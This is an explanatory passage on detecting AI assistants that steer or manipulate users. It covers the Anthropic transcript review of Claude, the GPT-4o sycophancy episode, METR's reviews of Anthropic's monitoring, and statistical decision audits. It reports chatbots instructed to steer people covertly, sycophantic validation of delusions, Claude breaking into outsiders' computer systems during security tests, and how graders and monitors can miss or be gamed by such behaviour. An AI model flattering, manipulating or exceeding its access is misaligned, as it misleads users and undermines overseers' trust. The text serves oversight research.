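The participants were mostly paid online volunteers, which could bias the results in either direction. People who know they are in a study may be unusually suspicious, and Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed to join studies involving deception. But people paid a fixed sum have a reason to finish quickly. Salvi and colleagues also asked participants not to look up the books online, which removed an easy way to check the chatbot's claims.

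The stakes were low, and shoppers spending hundreds of dollars of their own money would probably compare products more carefully than people choosing a free book. But low stakes cannot be the only reason people follow chatbots. In a trial with 6,474 people that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice about health, careers or relationships after one 20-minute conversation. Even when the recommendations were high-stakes, more than 60% followed them. That trial was about advice in general and did not test whether people noticed steering.

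The sessions were also short, and half the participants in the book experiment finished in about 11 minutes or less. Someone who uses the same assistant for months might learn to recognize its habits, or might trust it more and so check it less often. Live warnings could lose their effect over that time, since people learn to ignore warnings they see often.

Real sellers could also be more persuasive than these chatbots. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, but a store could promote whichever profitable product each customer was most likely to accept.

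Finally, the researchers instructed these chatbots to steer people. The experiments show that AI models can steer people who do not notice, but not how often an ordinary assistant does so without being instructed to.

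## Conversation logs and third-party transcript review

Finding out how often ordinary assistants steer people requires looking at ordinary conversations. In third-party transcript review, a person or program that took no part in a conversation examines the record of it, so the method does not depend on the shopper noticing anything. The reviewer's job resembles that of the observer in the cockpit, except that the reviewer works after the event.

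*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large review of this kind. The team used AI classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to review 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which holds the conversations.

### Beliefs, values and actions

The researchers looked for conversations that could leave people less able to see the world accurately and act on what they care about, which they call disempowerment. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the land is scrubland when endangered species live there. It might distort her values by pressing her to put economic needs first although she cares more about the forest. Even if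 she knows her own mind, her actions would be distorted if she asked the assistant to write her public comment and then sent one that did not reflect her position.

The classifiers rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. Anthropic gives the rates of severe cases in its summary of the study:

| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Share of conversations |
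|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or provides fabricated information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Values | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. But Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 each day in which it could severely distort somebody's beliefs.

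Claude graded the conversations. A small version of it discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger version rated the rest against written descriptions of each level and summarized the worrying ones. Software then grouped similar summaries so the researchers could see patterns without reading anyone's chat.

In one group of conversations, Claude agreed over dozens of exchanges that the user was a victim of organized surveillance, and treated technical glitches as proof. In another, it wrote messages to romantic interests, with instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours" before sending, and users apparently sent them word for word. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which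 made up about 40% of all use.

### Why this is not a rate of manipulation

The classifiers rated the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and explains the illness and so could badly mislead a patient, though most doctors don't. The researchers usually could not tell from a single chat what the user valued or what she did next.

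Potential for disempowerment also differs from manipulation. Anthropic stresses that these users were not "passively manipulated". They asked Claude what to do, or whether they were in the wrong, and mostly accepted the answer. When Claude risked distorting beliefs, it was usually by agreeing too eagerly with what the user already thought, and seldom by making things up. Someone who asks for a breakup text and gets one may have handed over a decision she should have made herself, but nobody steered her into the breakup.

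Some of the cases the study counted overlap with manipulation. Telling a man that he is a prophet because he would like to be one arguably exploits a weakness in his reasoning, whether or not the software has any aim in doing so. But the 1 in 1,300 figure leaves out manipulation that the classifiers could not detect, such as a false claim of a shortage, which they had no stock records to check. The figure could be too high or too low as an estimate of manipulation, and there is no way to tell which from the study.

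### What users thought of these conversations

Claude's users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which sends Anthropic the text of the whole conversation. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 of these rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-ups than average, whether the distortion was of beliefs, values or actions, so a company that relied on ratings would have counted them among its better conversations.

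The researchers then looked for conversations in which the distortion seemed to have happened. Approval fell well below average when users had apparently acted against their own values or adopted judgments that were not really theirs. But it stayed above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, even though some of them had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of those beliefs. Most users in this last group expressed no regret and kept believing.

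The method partly explains the fall in approval. A classifier can identify a message as out of character mainly when the user returns to say something like "I should have listened to my own intuition", and people who write that are likely to press thumbs-down. It misses users who sent a message, regretted it and never reopened the chat, which is one reason Sharma and colleagues treat their counts as minimums. In the December sample they found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and of distorted beliefs in 0.048%.

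The high ratings from people with false beliefs are harder to explain away, and they closely fit the argument about reporting. A thumbs-down is about the easiest report anyone could file. These users could have given one, but those who gave a rating were more likely than average to choose thumbs-up.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered too much

Users have quickly exposed AI flattery at least once. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it lavishly praise almost anything users said. Users posted screenshots of ChatGPT applauding absurd business ideas and, in one case, someone's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded on April 27 that the model had become too sycophantic, and the company began withdrawing the update the next day.

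In an account published on May 2, OpenAI wrote that its automatic tests of the update had looked good and that the small group of users who tried it before release had seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, which it thought had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

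So user complaints exposed the flattery after testing and ratings had failed to, which is a counterexample to the claim that users can never expose this sort of influence. But the conditions made it unusually easy to notice. ChatGPT changed over a few days, so people could compare it with the version they had used the week before. Some of the flattery was crude enough to be funny, and people could test for it by typing in a silly idea. Others could recognize it from screenshots without having been flattered themselves.

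The complaints established that the model flattered people, but they did not identify the users who had taken the praise seriously. Someone whom ChatGPT had congratulated on stopping her medication may well have pressed thumbs-up. OpenAI could withdraw the update without finding her. As in the case imagined earlier, a few people who noticed a tactic protected many who didn't.

Users have less to compare when a change is slow. Sharma and colleagues classified old conversations that Anthropic's users had rated and found that the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over about a year, particularly after May 2025. They cannot say what caused the rise. It began at about the time Anthropic released new models, but it unfolded over months, and the people who leave ratings may also have changed.

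The two companies' experiences also bear on whether training on approval teaches an assistant to steer people in ways they like. OpenAI thought its ratings had contributed to the flattery. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training according to how good people would find them. They took 360 invented prompts that invited a disempowering answer, had Claude write 32 answers to each, and let the preference model pick. Disempowering answers were about as common among its picks when it had more answers to choose from, so it neither favored them nor screened them out.

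### How a review works

To find out whether the store's shopping assistant manipulates people, a consumer agency needs the chats and the right to read them. The store could hand over its logs under a legal order or with shoppers' permission. Asking permission respects shoppers more, but the sample will be skewed if cautious people refuse more often than trusting ones. A shopper's permission also doesn't cover other people in the conversation, such as a boyfriend whose messages she pasted in for advice.

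The agency then draws a random sample from a complete list of chats, which can be hard to get even for the company that owns the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 141,000 transcripts of the company's own security tests, not customers' chats, for cases in which Claude had broken into outsiders' computer systems. The search found three. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts to share with outside evaluators, Anthropic found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

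Before anyone reads the transcripts, the agency writes a coding guide that defines manipulation and gives examples. The Claude study used descriptions of severity for this purpose. For beliefs, it rated failing to correct a mistaken statistic as mild, validating a questionable belief as moderate and confirming a delusion as severe. A guide for sales chats would have to cover hard cases, such as whether "most customers choose this one" is undue pressure if it is true. It should also require coders to read whole conversations. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic warns a model may handle the first message well and go wrong by the fifth.

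At least two coders then rate the same chats without seeing each other's answers. Simple agreement between them can mislead when manipulation is rare. Say that each coder flags 50 of 1,000 chats, but only 25 of those are the same ones. They agree on 950 chats, or 95%, mostly because both passed the harmless ones. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement observed (*p*ₒ) with the agreement expected from chance (*p*ₑ):

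κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Two coders who each flagged 5% of chats at random would agree 90.5% of the time. These coders agreed 95% of the time, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They disagreed on two thirds of the chats that either had flagged, so the agency ought to rewrite its guide before trusting the results.

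It must also decide in advance what happens to a flagged chat. For instance, a senior reviewer might check the chat against the stock records, and if the shortage is false, somebody might have to stop the assistant and tell the shopper. If nobody tells her, the review may produce a good statistic while she still doesn't know about the other thirty-nine machines.

### How many transcripts to read

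If 1 conversation in 1,300 contains a severe case, the chance that a random sample of *n* conversations includes at least one is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − 1/1,300)ⁿ

The chance that the sample includes at least one case reaches 95% at about 3,900 conversations. Dividing 3 by the rate gives the approximate number needed. For severe distortion of values, at 1 in 2,100, the agency would need about 6,300 conversations, and for actions, at 1 in 6,000, about 18,000. At five minutes each, reading 3,900 conversations would take one person about eight weeks of full-time work.

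The calculation assumes that the reader recognizes every case they read. A reader who misses half of them must read twice as many chats, about 7,800, for the same chance of catching one.

Finding one case also doesn't show how common such cases are. An agency that read 3,900 chats and found three cases could say only that the true rate was probably between 1 in 450 and 1 in 6,300. If it found none, and its readers never missed a case, it could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,300. At a store with a million chats a year, a rate below that limit could still mean more than 700 manipulated shoppers.

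Reviewers can save effort by sampling where they expect trouble. In relationships and lifestyle, 8% of conversations have moderate or severe potential for distortion, so a sample of 36 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But the agency has to know where to look, and sampling conversations about relationships won't reveal problems in conversations about other topics, such as dishwashers.

### What a flag is worth

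A classifier can read every conversation, which removes the sampling problem and creates another. Suppose that it catches 95% of severe cases and wrongly flags only 1% of everything else. With a rate of 1 in 1,300, it would do this in 1.3 million conversations:

| | Severe cases | Other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,299,000 |
| Flagged | 950 | 12,990 |

Severe cases are so rare that only 950 of the 13,940 flags, or about 7%, are correct. For half the flags to be correct, no more than about 1 in 1,370 harmless conversations could be flagged.

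A second reading of the flagged conversations by human reviewers helps a lot. If the reviewers recognize 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirm 5% of the others, they confirm 855 real cases and about 650 false ones, so 57% of the confirmed cases are real. This works only if the reviewers and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. If an angry but harmless argument looks like manipulation to both, the second reading removes far fewer of the false ones.

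Anthropic used two stages when it widened its search for break-ins to about 481 million transcripts. According to Anthropic, an automatic scan first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as serious. A program can easily spot a web address, but no similar marker distinguishes a manipulative sales chat from an honest one.

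The same arithmetic applies to the Claude study. If its classifiers wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe for beliefs, about two thirds of the cases counted in its 1 in 1,300 rate would be false positives. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

### How accurate the reviewers are

Sharma and colleagues checked their classifiers against human ratings, and more than 95% of the classifiers' ratings fell within one level of the human rating. The small model that did the first sorting discarded about a tenth of the conversations with something moderate or severe in them.

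"Within one level" is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A grader who marked every conversation "mild" would meet it in all but the severe cases. On a random batch of Claude conversations, that grader would score above 99.9% for beliefs while missing every severe case. The test set presumably contained a larger share of serious cases, which would make the 95% result more impressive than this comparison suggests, but 95% is still not the share of severe cases that the classifier caught.

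One classifier looked for users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but the second most common pattern in the conversations it flagged was the reverse, with users demanding that Claude defer to them, in some cases by calling them "Master". In the experiment with the preference model, the grader sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference between them. It also sometimes judged identical advice differently depending on whether the answer included a phrase like "but you know best". An assistant trained on such a grader's verdicts could learn to add the phrase while still steering people.

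All of these figures concern disempowerment. Neither Smith and colleagues' software nor the detection methods that Shen and colleagues tried did well at detecting manipulation itself from the text alone.

Researchers usually judge the software by comparing it with human readers, but that comparison does not show how accurate the readers are. Two readers can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Measuring their accuracy requires conversations in which researchers already know whether the chatbot was steering the user, such as those from the book experiment. Researchers could give outside readers those transcripts and ask which titles the chatbot was promoting. Most participants did not report the steering, and a reader who sees only the same words could easily miss it too.

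### What a transcript leaves out

Someone who reads only one of the persuading chatbot's conversations about books would see a well-read assistant with definite tastes. A reader who also has the chatbot's instructions, which list the titles to promote, can see that it may be recommending those books because it was told to. Reviewers therefore need the instructions as well as the chat, but the instructions will not always help. If an assistant learned to favor expensive machines because its training rewarded the sales, its instructions will not mention that preference.

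A truthful but one-sided conversation can also mislead the reviewer. Someone who knows nothing about dishwashers may read a one-sided sales chat and think the shopper got good advice. An AI reviewer may be no harder to persuade. In the Claude study, the reviewer and the assistant were both versions of Claude. If Claude tends to find a certain kind of answer reasonable, it could miss the fault both when writing the answer and when grading it, though the overlap doesn't show that Claude was lenient with itself.

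Sharma and colleagues also could not follow one person from week to week, because they examined each conversation separately, partly to protect privacy. Steering spread over months of occasional remarks and suggestions might look harmless in every transcript. Anthropic acknowledges a similar weakness in its safeguards, which operate mainly on individual exchanges and may not detect patterns that build up.

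Reviewers may detect manipulation of operators more easily than manipulation of shoppers. When the purchasing assistant tells the manager that a supplier's offer ends at five o'clock, a complete log should also contain the supplier's email, because the assistant had to read it. A reviewer can compare the two and see that the email mentions no deadline. This works for facts the assistant distorted or invented, but less well if the assistant never looked up the better supplier, because the log then contains nothing to compare.

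### Privacy and its price

People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and trouble at work, so a stranger who read these conversations to protect them from manipulation would harm them in another way, by invading their privacy. To address this, the researchers in the Claude study read descriptions of whole groups of conversations instead of transcripts, with illustrative phrases in place of users' exact words.

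Because of that protection, a reader of the published study cannot check any particular description against its conversation, and Sharma and colleagues found during development that the two did not always match. The protection presumably also prevented anyone from stepping in. In some of the severe cases, Claude had encouraged users' delusions of persecution. A researcher who reads about those users only as a group cannot tell any of them that something has gone wrong, whereas NASA's analysts can telephone a pilot who sent in a name.

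A reviewer could, for example, let users opt in to a review in which a human may read their chats and follow up with them. Those who opt in would not be a representative sample, but their chats might still be useful for testing the classifiers before using them on everyone else's conversations.

### Who gets to look

Anthropic had the conversations and was willing to publish unflattering results about its own product. Sharma and colleagues also released their prompts and rating scales so that other companies could run the same analysis. But an outsider who doubts the 1 in 1,300 figure cannot repeat the analysis on the same chats, and a company that found something worse could choose not to publish it.

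*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers faced the same problem of access as in the dishwasher sale, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its report. They could judge the report's reasoning and the examples Anthropic included, but they had no logs to search for examples it had left out.

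METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but it called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, though METR made some minor changes after the company commented on a draft.

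Giving a reviewer more access does not always let the public check more. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR analyzed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who conceded that this makes it harder for others to "check METR's work" but said that the details were commercially sensitive. METR could state that there were redactions and describe which of its conclusions depended on them, but readers have to trust METR about the rest. According to KSL, METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

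UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a newer arrangement that goes further. The researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic has given up the right to block what they publish, but it can still ask them to remove certain kinds of information, including customer data.

That exception is reasonable, but for manipulation the customers' conversations are the main evidence. An evaluator might be able to publish the coding guide and the number of manipulative chats, but none of the chats. Readers could then check the definitions and the arithmetic, but not whether the coders had applied the definitions sensibly. Invented examples would help a little, and so would having a second group of evaluators code the same conversations under the same secrecy.

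An evaluator working at Anthropic would also lack the records needed to review some cases. When a store builds a shopping assistant on another company's model, the store writes the assistant's instructions and keeps its own stock records, so the evaluator would have to get both from the store.

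## Decision audits that compare choices with and without the AI

A decision audit compares what people choose with and without the AI. If 30% of customers who use the store's sales assistant buy the expensive dishwasher, against 20% of similar customers who use only the website's search box, the assistant is probably changing what people buy. This can happen even if each purchase looks sensible and every sentence in the chats is true. An auditor can find the difference by counting purchases, without a report from a shopper or an incriminating transcript.

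Finding similar customers to compare is hard. People who ask an assistant for help may have more money to spend, or less idea of what they want, and either could explain the difference in their choices. Auditors can address this by withholding the advice at random, by having someone else decide the same cases, or by checking whether many decisions favor one party.

### Withholding the advice at random

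In the purchasing office, the company can let chance determine which orders come with the AI's advice:

1. The assistant writes a recommendation for every order, and the software stores it.
2. For each order, a random draw determines whether the manager sees the recommendation.
3. The manager chooses a supplier either way, from the same quotes.
4. The auditor compares how often the manager's choice matches the stored recommendation in the two groups.

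Because the draw is random, the orders in the two groups should be alike apart from the advice. The manager will often agree with the assistant by coincidence, and the auditor needs the hidden recommendations to measure how often.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that compared bail decisions made with and without a formula's recommendation. The formula used age and criminal history to recommend either cash bail or release without a deposit, and the judge saw the recommendation in a random subset of hearings.

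| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Agreement rose by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical variation from chance alone) of 2.0. Researchers usually take a result seriously when it is more than about two standard errors from zero, so the recommendations did influence the judge, though not by much. The judge imposed bail about equally often with or without them, so they seem to have mainly affected which defendants had to pay. Anyone who tracked only the total would have missed this influence.

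### Having someone else decide the same case

A company that doesn't want to hide advice from its managers can check their decisions afterward. It draws a random sample of completed orders and asks a second buyer to pick a supplier for each, using the original quotes and the company's list of requirements. The second buyer doesn't see the assistant's summary, its recommendation or the first manager's choice.

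Two competent buyers will often disagree without any AI, so a disagreement proves nothing by itself. The auditor should check whether the disagreements favor one supplier. Suppose that in 200 orders, the manager alone chose Supplier A 30 times and the second buyer alone chose it 10 times. Ordinary differences of opinion should split about evenly, and chance would produce a split as lopsided as 30 to 10 less than once in 400 tries.

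However, the manager may simply prefer Supplier A. To rule that out, the auditor needs a second set of orders that the same manager handled without the assistant. If the manager favored Supplier A in those too, the assistant is probably not the cause.

### Counting how often choices favor one side

Suppose the store lets an auditor test its assistant. As in the book experiment, software picks a random fifth of the dishwashers for the assistant to favor, with a new pick for each shopper. Shoppers who aren't steered will then choose a favored machine 20% of the time. If the software picked only once and happened to include the bestseller, the share would exceed 20% without any steering.

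In 200 purchases, the auditor expects about 40 favored machines and finds 54, or 27%. The standard error of a share *p* in *n* decisions is:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

The excess is 7 points, or about 2.5 standard errors. Without steering, a share that high would occur in only about 1 in 100 audits.

Detecting a smaller tilt takes a much larger sample, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of decisions. Halving the tilt roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed. Luck can also hide a tilt, so the last column lists how many purchases an auditor needs for an 80% chance of finding one at the usual threshold of about two standard errors.

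| Share that steering produces | Purchases at which the excess equals 2.5 standard errors | Purchases for an 80% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 204 | 270 |
| 24% | 625 | 820 |
| 22% | 2,500 | 3,200 |
| 21% | 10,000 | 12,700 |

One purchase is very weak evidence of steering. If an auditor starts out thinking the assistant is equally likely to be neutral or to produce the 27% share, seeing one shopper buy a favored machine should raise the auditor's probability of steering from 50% to only 57%. Even with all 200 purchases, the auditor can't tell which shoppers the assistant steered, because about 40 of the 54 who bought a favored machine would have done so anyway, and the count doesn't distinguish them from the other 14.

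A real store would favor its most profitable machines, which might also be its most popular, so 20% would no longer be the right comparison. The auditor would have to estimate the unsteered share from shoppers who didn't use the assistant, and that estimate has its own sampling error. With 200 shoppers in each group, a gap between 20% and 27% is only about 1.7 standard errors. It would take about 455 shoppers in each group to reach 2.5. An auditor who checks 100 brands for favoritism should expect about one to reach 2.5 standard errors by chance.

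### Testing the advice directly

Auditors can collect large samples cheaply by querying the AI directly, without shoppers. Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, asked seven models, most of them small, to choose among five invented family doctors. They randomly varied each doctor's name, fee, patient rating and place in the list, and collected 40,068 usable answers. Ratings and fees mattered most, but a woman's name raised a doctor's chances of being chosen by 2.5 percentage points, and being listed first helped as much as an $11 lower fee.

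Gender or ethnicity appeared in no more than 0.03% of the reasons the models gave. Like the shoppers choosing stockings, the models gave other explanations, so a patient who asked why the AI had picked a certain doctor would have learned nothing about the bias.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of applications that differed in one detail. Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the application mentioned that the applicant belonged to a minority religion. When this detail reversed the decision, the model cited religion in its written reasoning only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, it treated the same level of debt as a serious problem in one application and as acceptable in the other. Arcuschin and colleagues call any systematic shift a bias and leave open whether a particular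 shift is wrong.

The store's auditor could use the same method to find out whose interests the assistant serves. The auditor would give it the same customer and the same two dishwashers many times, changing only which machine earned the store more. If the recommendation changed with the profit, the machines' water use and width could not explain the change.

When a model favors some options over others, the reason can be hard to interpret without a swap of this kind. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked for recommendations in several fields repeatedly ranked AI-related options first. That suits the companies that make the models, but some of those options may also be good ones.

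Tests of an AI's advice alone can't establish whether anyone follows it, but comparing decisions made with and without the AI can help. In a hiring experiment cited in *BiasLab* (2026), people who had no AI chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates, while people with a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favored up to 90% of the time.

### Steelworkers who did not complain

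One of the best-documented comparisons of audits with complaints involves human pension advisers. In 2017 the steelmaker Tata Steel separated from the British Steel Pension Scheme, and members had to decide what to do with their pensions. About 7,700 of them took professional advice, gave up a guaranteed income for life and moved their savings into pensions that could lose money. Most advisers got paid only if the member transferred, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the British Steel Pension Scheme* (2022).

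The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, had 365 of the advisers' files reviewed. The reviewers considered what a competent adviser should have known at the time, without hindsight. The FCA's *Consumer redress scheme for unsuitable advice* (2022) reports that the advice was unsuitable in an estimated 46% of cases, with a margin of error from 37% to 54%, and that in another 14% the file lacked the information to judge.

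By then, about 800 members, or 11%, had complained to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with financial firms. The National Audit Office also counted claims to the compensation scheme for customers of failed firms, bringing the total to 1,878, or 25%. If 46% of the 7,700 transfers were unsuitable, there were about 3,500 unsuitable transfers, so even if every complaint and claim was justified, they covered only about half of them. This was four years after the transfers, and the regulator had written to all the members and held local events to encourage them to complain.

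In a 2017 survey, 263 of the 288 members who answered the question believed their adviser had acted in their best interests. Later FCA research found that many members did not know their advice had been unsuitable, while others felt uncomfortable complaining to their adviser. The published figures don't show how many members failed to complain for each reason.

The Ombudsman upheld 98% of members' complaints about unsuitable advice. In the earlier example of manipulative chats, mistaken reports far outnumbered correct ones because only 1% of conversations were manipulative. Here nearly half of the advice was bad, so a complaint had a good chance of being correct before anyone investigated it.

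The file review also had limits. Where the regulator's staff reviewed the files, a second person checked every file they had rated unsuitable but only 20% of the rest, according to the FCA. That catches wrongful accusations more reliably than missed cases. The reviewers also worked from the adviser's own file, so they were less independent than a second buyer who has never seen the assistant's argument.

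Unsuitable advice is not necessarily manipulative. The National Audit Office describes firms that had little experience of such transfers, collected too little information and gave too much weight to members' wish to leave. A UK parliamentary committee concluded that the regulatory system had left members "open to being manipulated" by advisers who profited from bad advice. The file review could not establish how many advisers had manipulated members.

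### Three questions about one pension

The regulator's reviewers asked whether the advice was unsuitable and whether it had caused the member to transfer, and the regulator treated both questions as separate from whether the member had lost money. In the vast majority of cases, the reviewers found that the advice had caused the transfer.

Whether unsuitable advice had left members worse off changed with the markets. In 2022 the FCA estimated that 94% of unsuitably advised members had lost money, with an average loss of about £60,000. Firms then had to review their remaining cases, and by April 2024 they had rated 49% of the advice unsuitable, close to the original estimate of the unsuitable share. But the FCA said that in about 70% of the unsuitable cases the member was due no payment, because a guaranteed retirement income had become cheaper to buy. An auditor who judged the advice only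 by its results would have rated much of it harmful in 2022 and harmless two years later.

The payments may not have made up for the bad advice. The Complaints Commissioner, who handles complaints about the regulator, wrote in the *Interim Response to the FCA's Response to the BSPS Final Report* (2026) that steelworkers had not been put back in the position they would otherwise have been in.

### Good advice changes decisions too

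If people decide differently with an AI than without it, the AI influenced them, but it didn't necessarily manipulate them, because helpful advice also changes decisions.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool that checks clinicians' work at 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. It reads the notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red signal before continuing. The clinics gave the tool to a random half of their clinicians. For the rest, it ran in a "shadow mode" that recorded its warnings without showing them.

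In the first month, clinicians who saw the red warnings left the problem unresolved almost as often as those who did not. The clinics could tell from the shadow records that clinicians were largely ignoring the tool, and began coaching them to use it.

Physicians rated 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. By this standard, the AI improved the clinicians' decisions. At the bail hearings in Wisconsin, the recommendations changed some decisions without making them more accurate. Neither result suggests that anyone was manipulated.

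The standard of correctness also needs checking. The physicians in the Kenyan study read the clinicians' notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI funded the study, supplied the model behind the tool and selected the physicians. A later randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed 9,691 patients in the same clinic network. Treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it, according to ReachMD. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes better decisions but no significant change in patients' short-term results.

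In bail cases, nobody can observe whether a defendant whom the judge kept in jail would have committed a crime if released, so the error rates with and without the advice are both unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment still allows a fair comparison of the two rates.

In the dishwasher store, the auditor may have no agreed standard for a correct purchase but can still ask who benefited. If the assistant sells pricier machines because it truthfully tells people that they use half the water, it should also sell more of the water-saving machines that earn the store little money. If its recommendations instead shift whenever a manufacturer raises the store's commission, even though the machines have not changed, good advice is unlikely to explain the sales.

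Even if an audit shows that the assistant steered buyers toward more profitable machines, it does not show how. The assistant might have invented a shortage, or it might only have listed those machines first. Purchase records show the choice but not the method, and whether the assistant manipulated the buyer depends on the method. If an assistant frightened a smoker into quitting with a made-up statistic, her decision would improve and nobody would earn a commission, so an audit that checked for worse decisions and for commissions would miss the manipulation. Investigators can use the audit to choose which products and weeks to examine, but someone still has to read the chats.

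An audit that finds no difference can also mislead. If the assistant pushes wealthy shoppers toward expensive machines and talks poorer ones into cheap machines with costly repair plans, the average price may not change. The auditor would have to make the comparison within each group, with fewer purchases in each.

### When the second reviewer is not independent

The second buyer's opinion is useful only if the assistant has not shaped it. Removing the assistant's recommendation is easy, but the assistant may also have chosen which suppliers to ask for quotes. If it never contacted the cheapest one, both buyers will miss that supplier. In at least some of the sampled cases, the second buyer should be able to search for suppliers from scratch, though this takes much longer than reading three quotes.

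A reviewer who relies on a related AI may share the assistant's mistakes, the same risk as when Claude graded its own conversations. In the Kenyan study, the tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Korom and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, grade the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 22% fewer treatment errors by GPT-4.1's grading and 13% fewer by the physicians' grading. The figures fit either of two explanations: GPT-4.1 may have graded more consistently, or it may have rated decisions that resembled its own more favorably.

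The AI can also influence decisions people make without it. During the study, the share of visits that began with a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool, apparently because they had learned to avoid the mistakes it flagged. Bad advice could have a similar lasting effect. A purchasing manager who has heard for months that Supplier A is reliable may choose it even when the software hides the recommendation. Orders placed with and without the recommendation would then look alike, and the auditor would underestimate the assistant's influence.

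*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) proposes that a judge's response to an algorithm depends partly on how many cases come with its advice, so the design of an experiment can affect its result. Assigning each person to work either with or without the tool, as the Kenyan clinics did, reduces this problem, but it leaves the auditor with about 100 clinicians to compare instead of thousands of separate decisions. Colleagues in the same clinic can also still talk to each other.

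### Tastes, and values that move slowly

Many choices have no right answer. If one person picks a quiet hotel and another would have picked a lively one, the difference doesn't show that the first person chose badly. Randomly withholding the AI's advice still shows whether it changed the choice, and auditors can still check whether choices lean toward whoever funds the assistant. But suppose a chatbot makes people slightly more likely to leave their partners, and nobody profits. An auditor could measure the effect but would have no way to tell whether it was harmful.

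One possible standard is what users say matters to them before they talk to the AI. The auditor could record their answers and later compare them with their choices. If a shopper wrote that she wanted the cheapest reliable machine and then bought the most expensive one, her case would deserve a closer look. But people also learn from good conversations what they care about, and an auditor using this standard would count that as a fault.

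The audit fails entirely if the AI has already changed the priorities that managers report. After a year with an assistant that keeps praising fast delivery, a manager may care more about speed than price and say so sincerely. Every order would then match the manager's stated priorities. To detect the change, the company would have to give the assistant to a random half of its offices and compare what managers in the two halves valued a year later. Few companies would wait that long, and once every office has the assistant, no comparison group remains.

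### What it costs to hide useful advice

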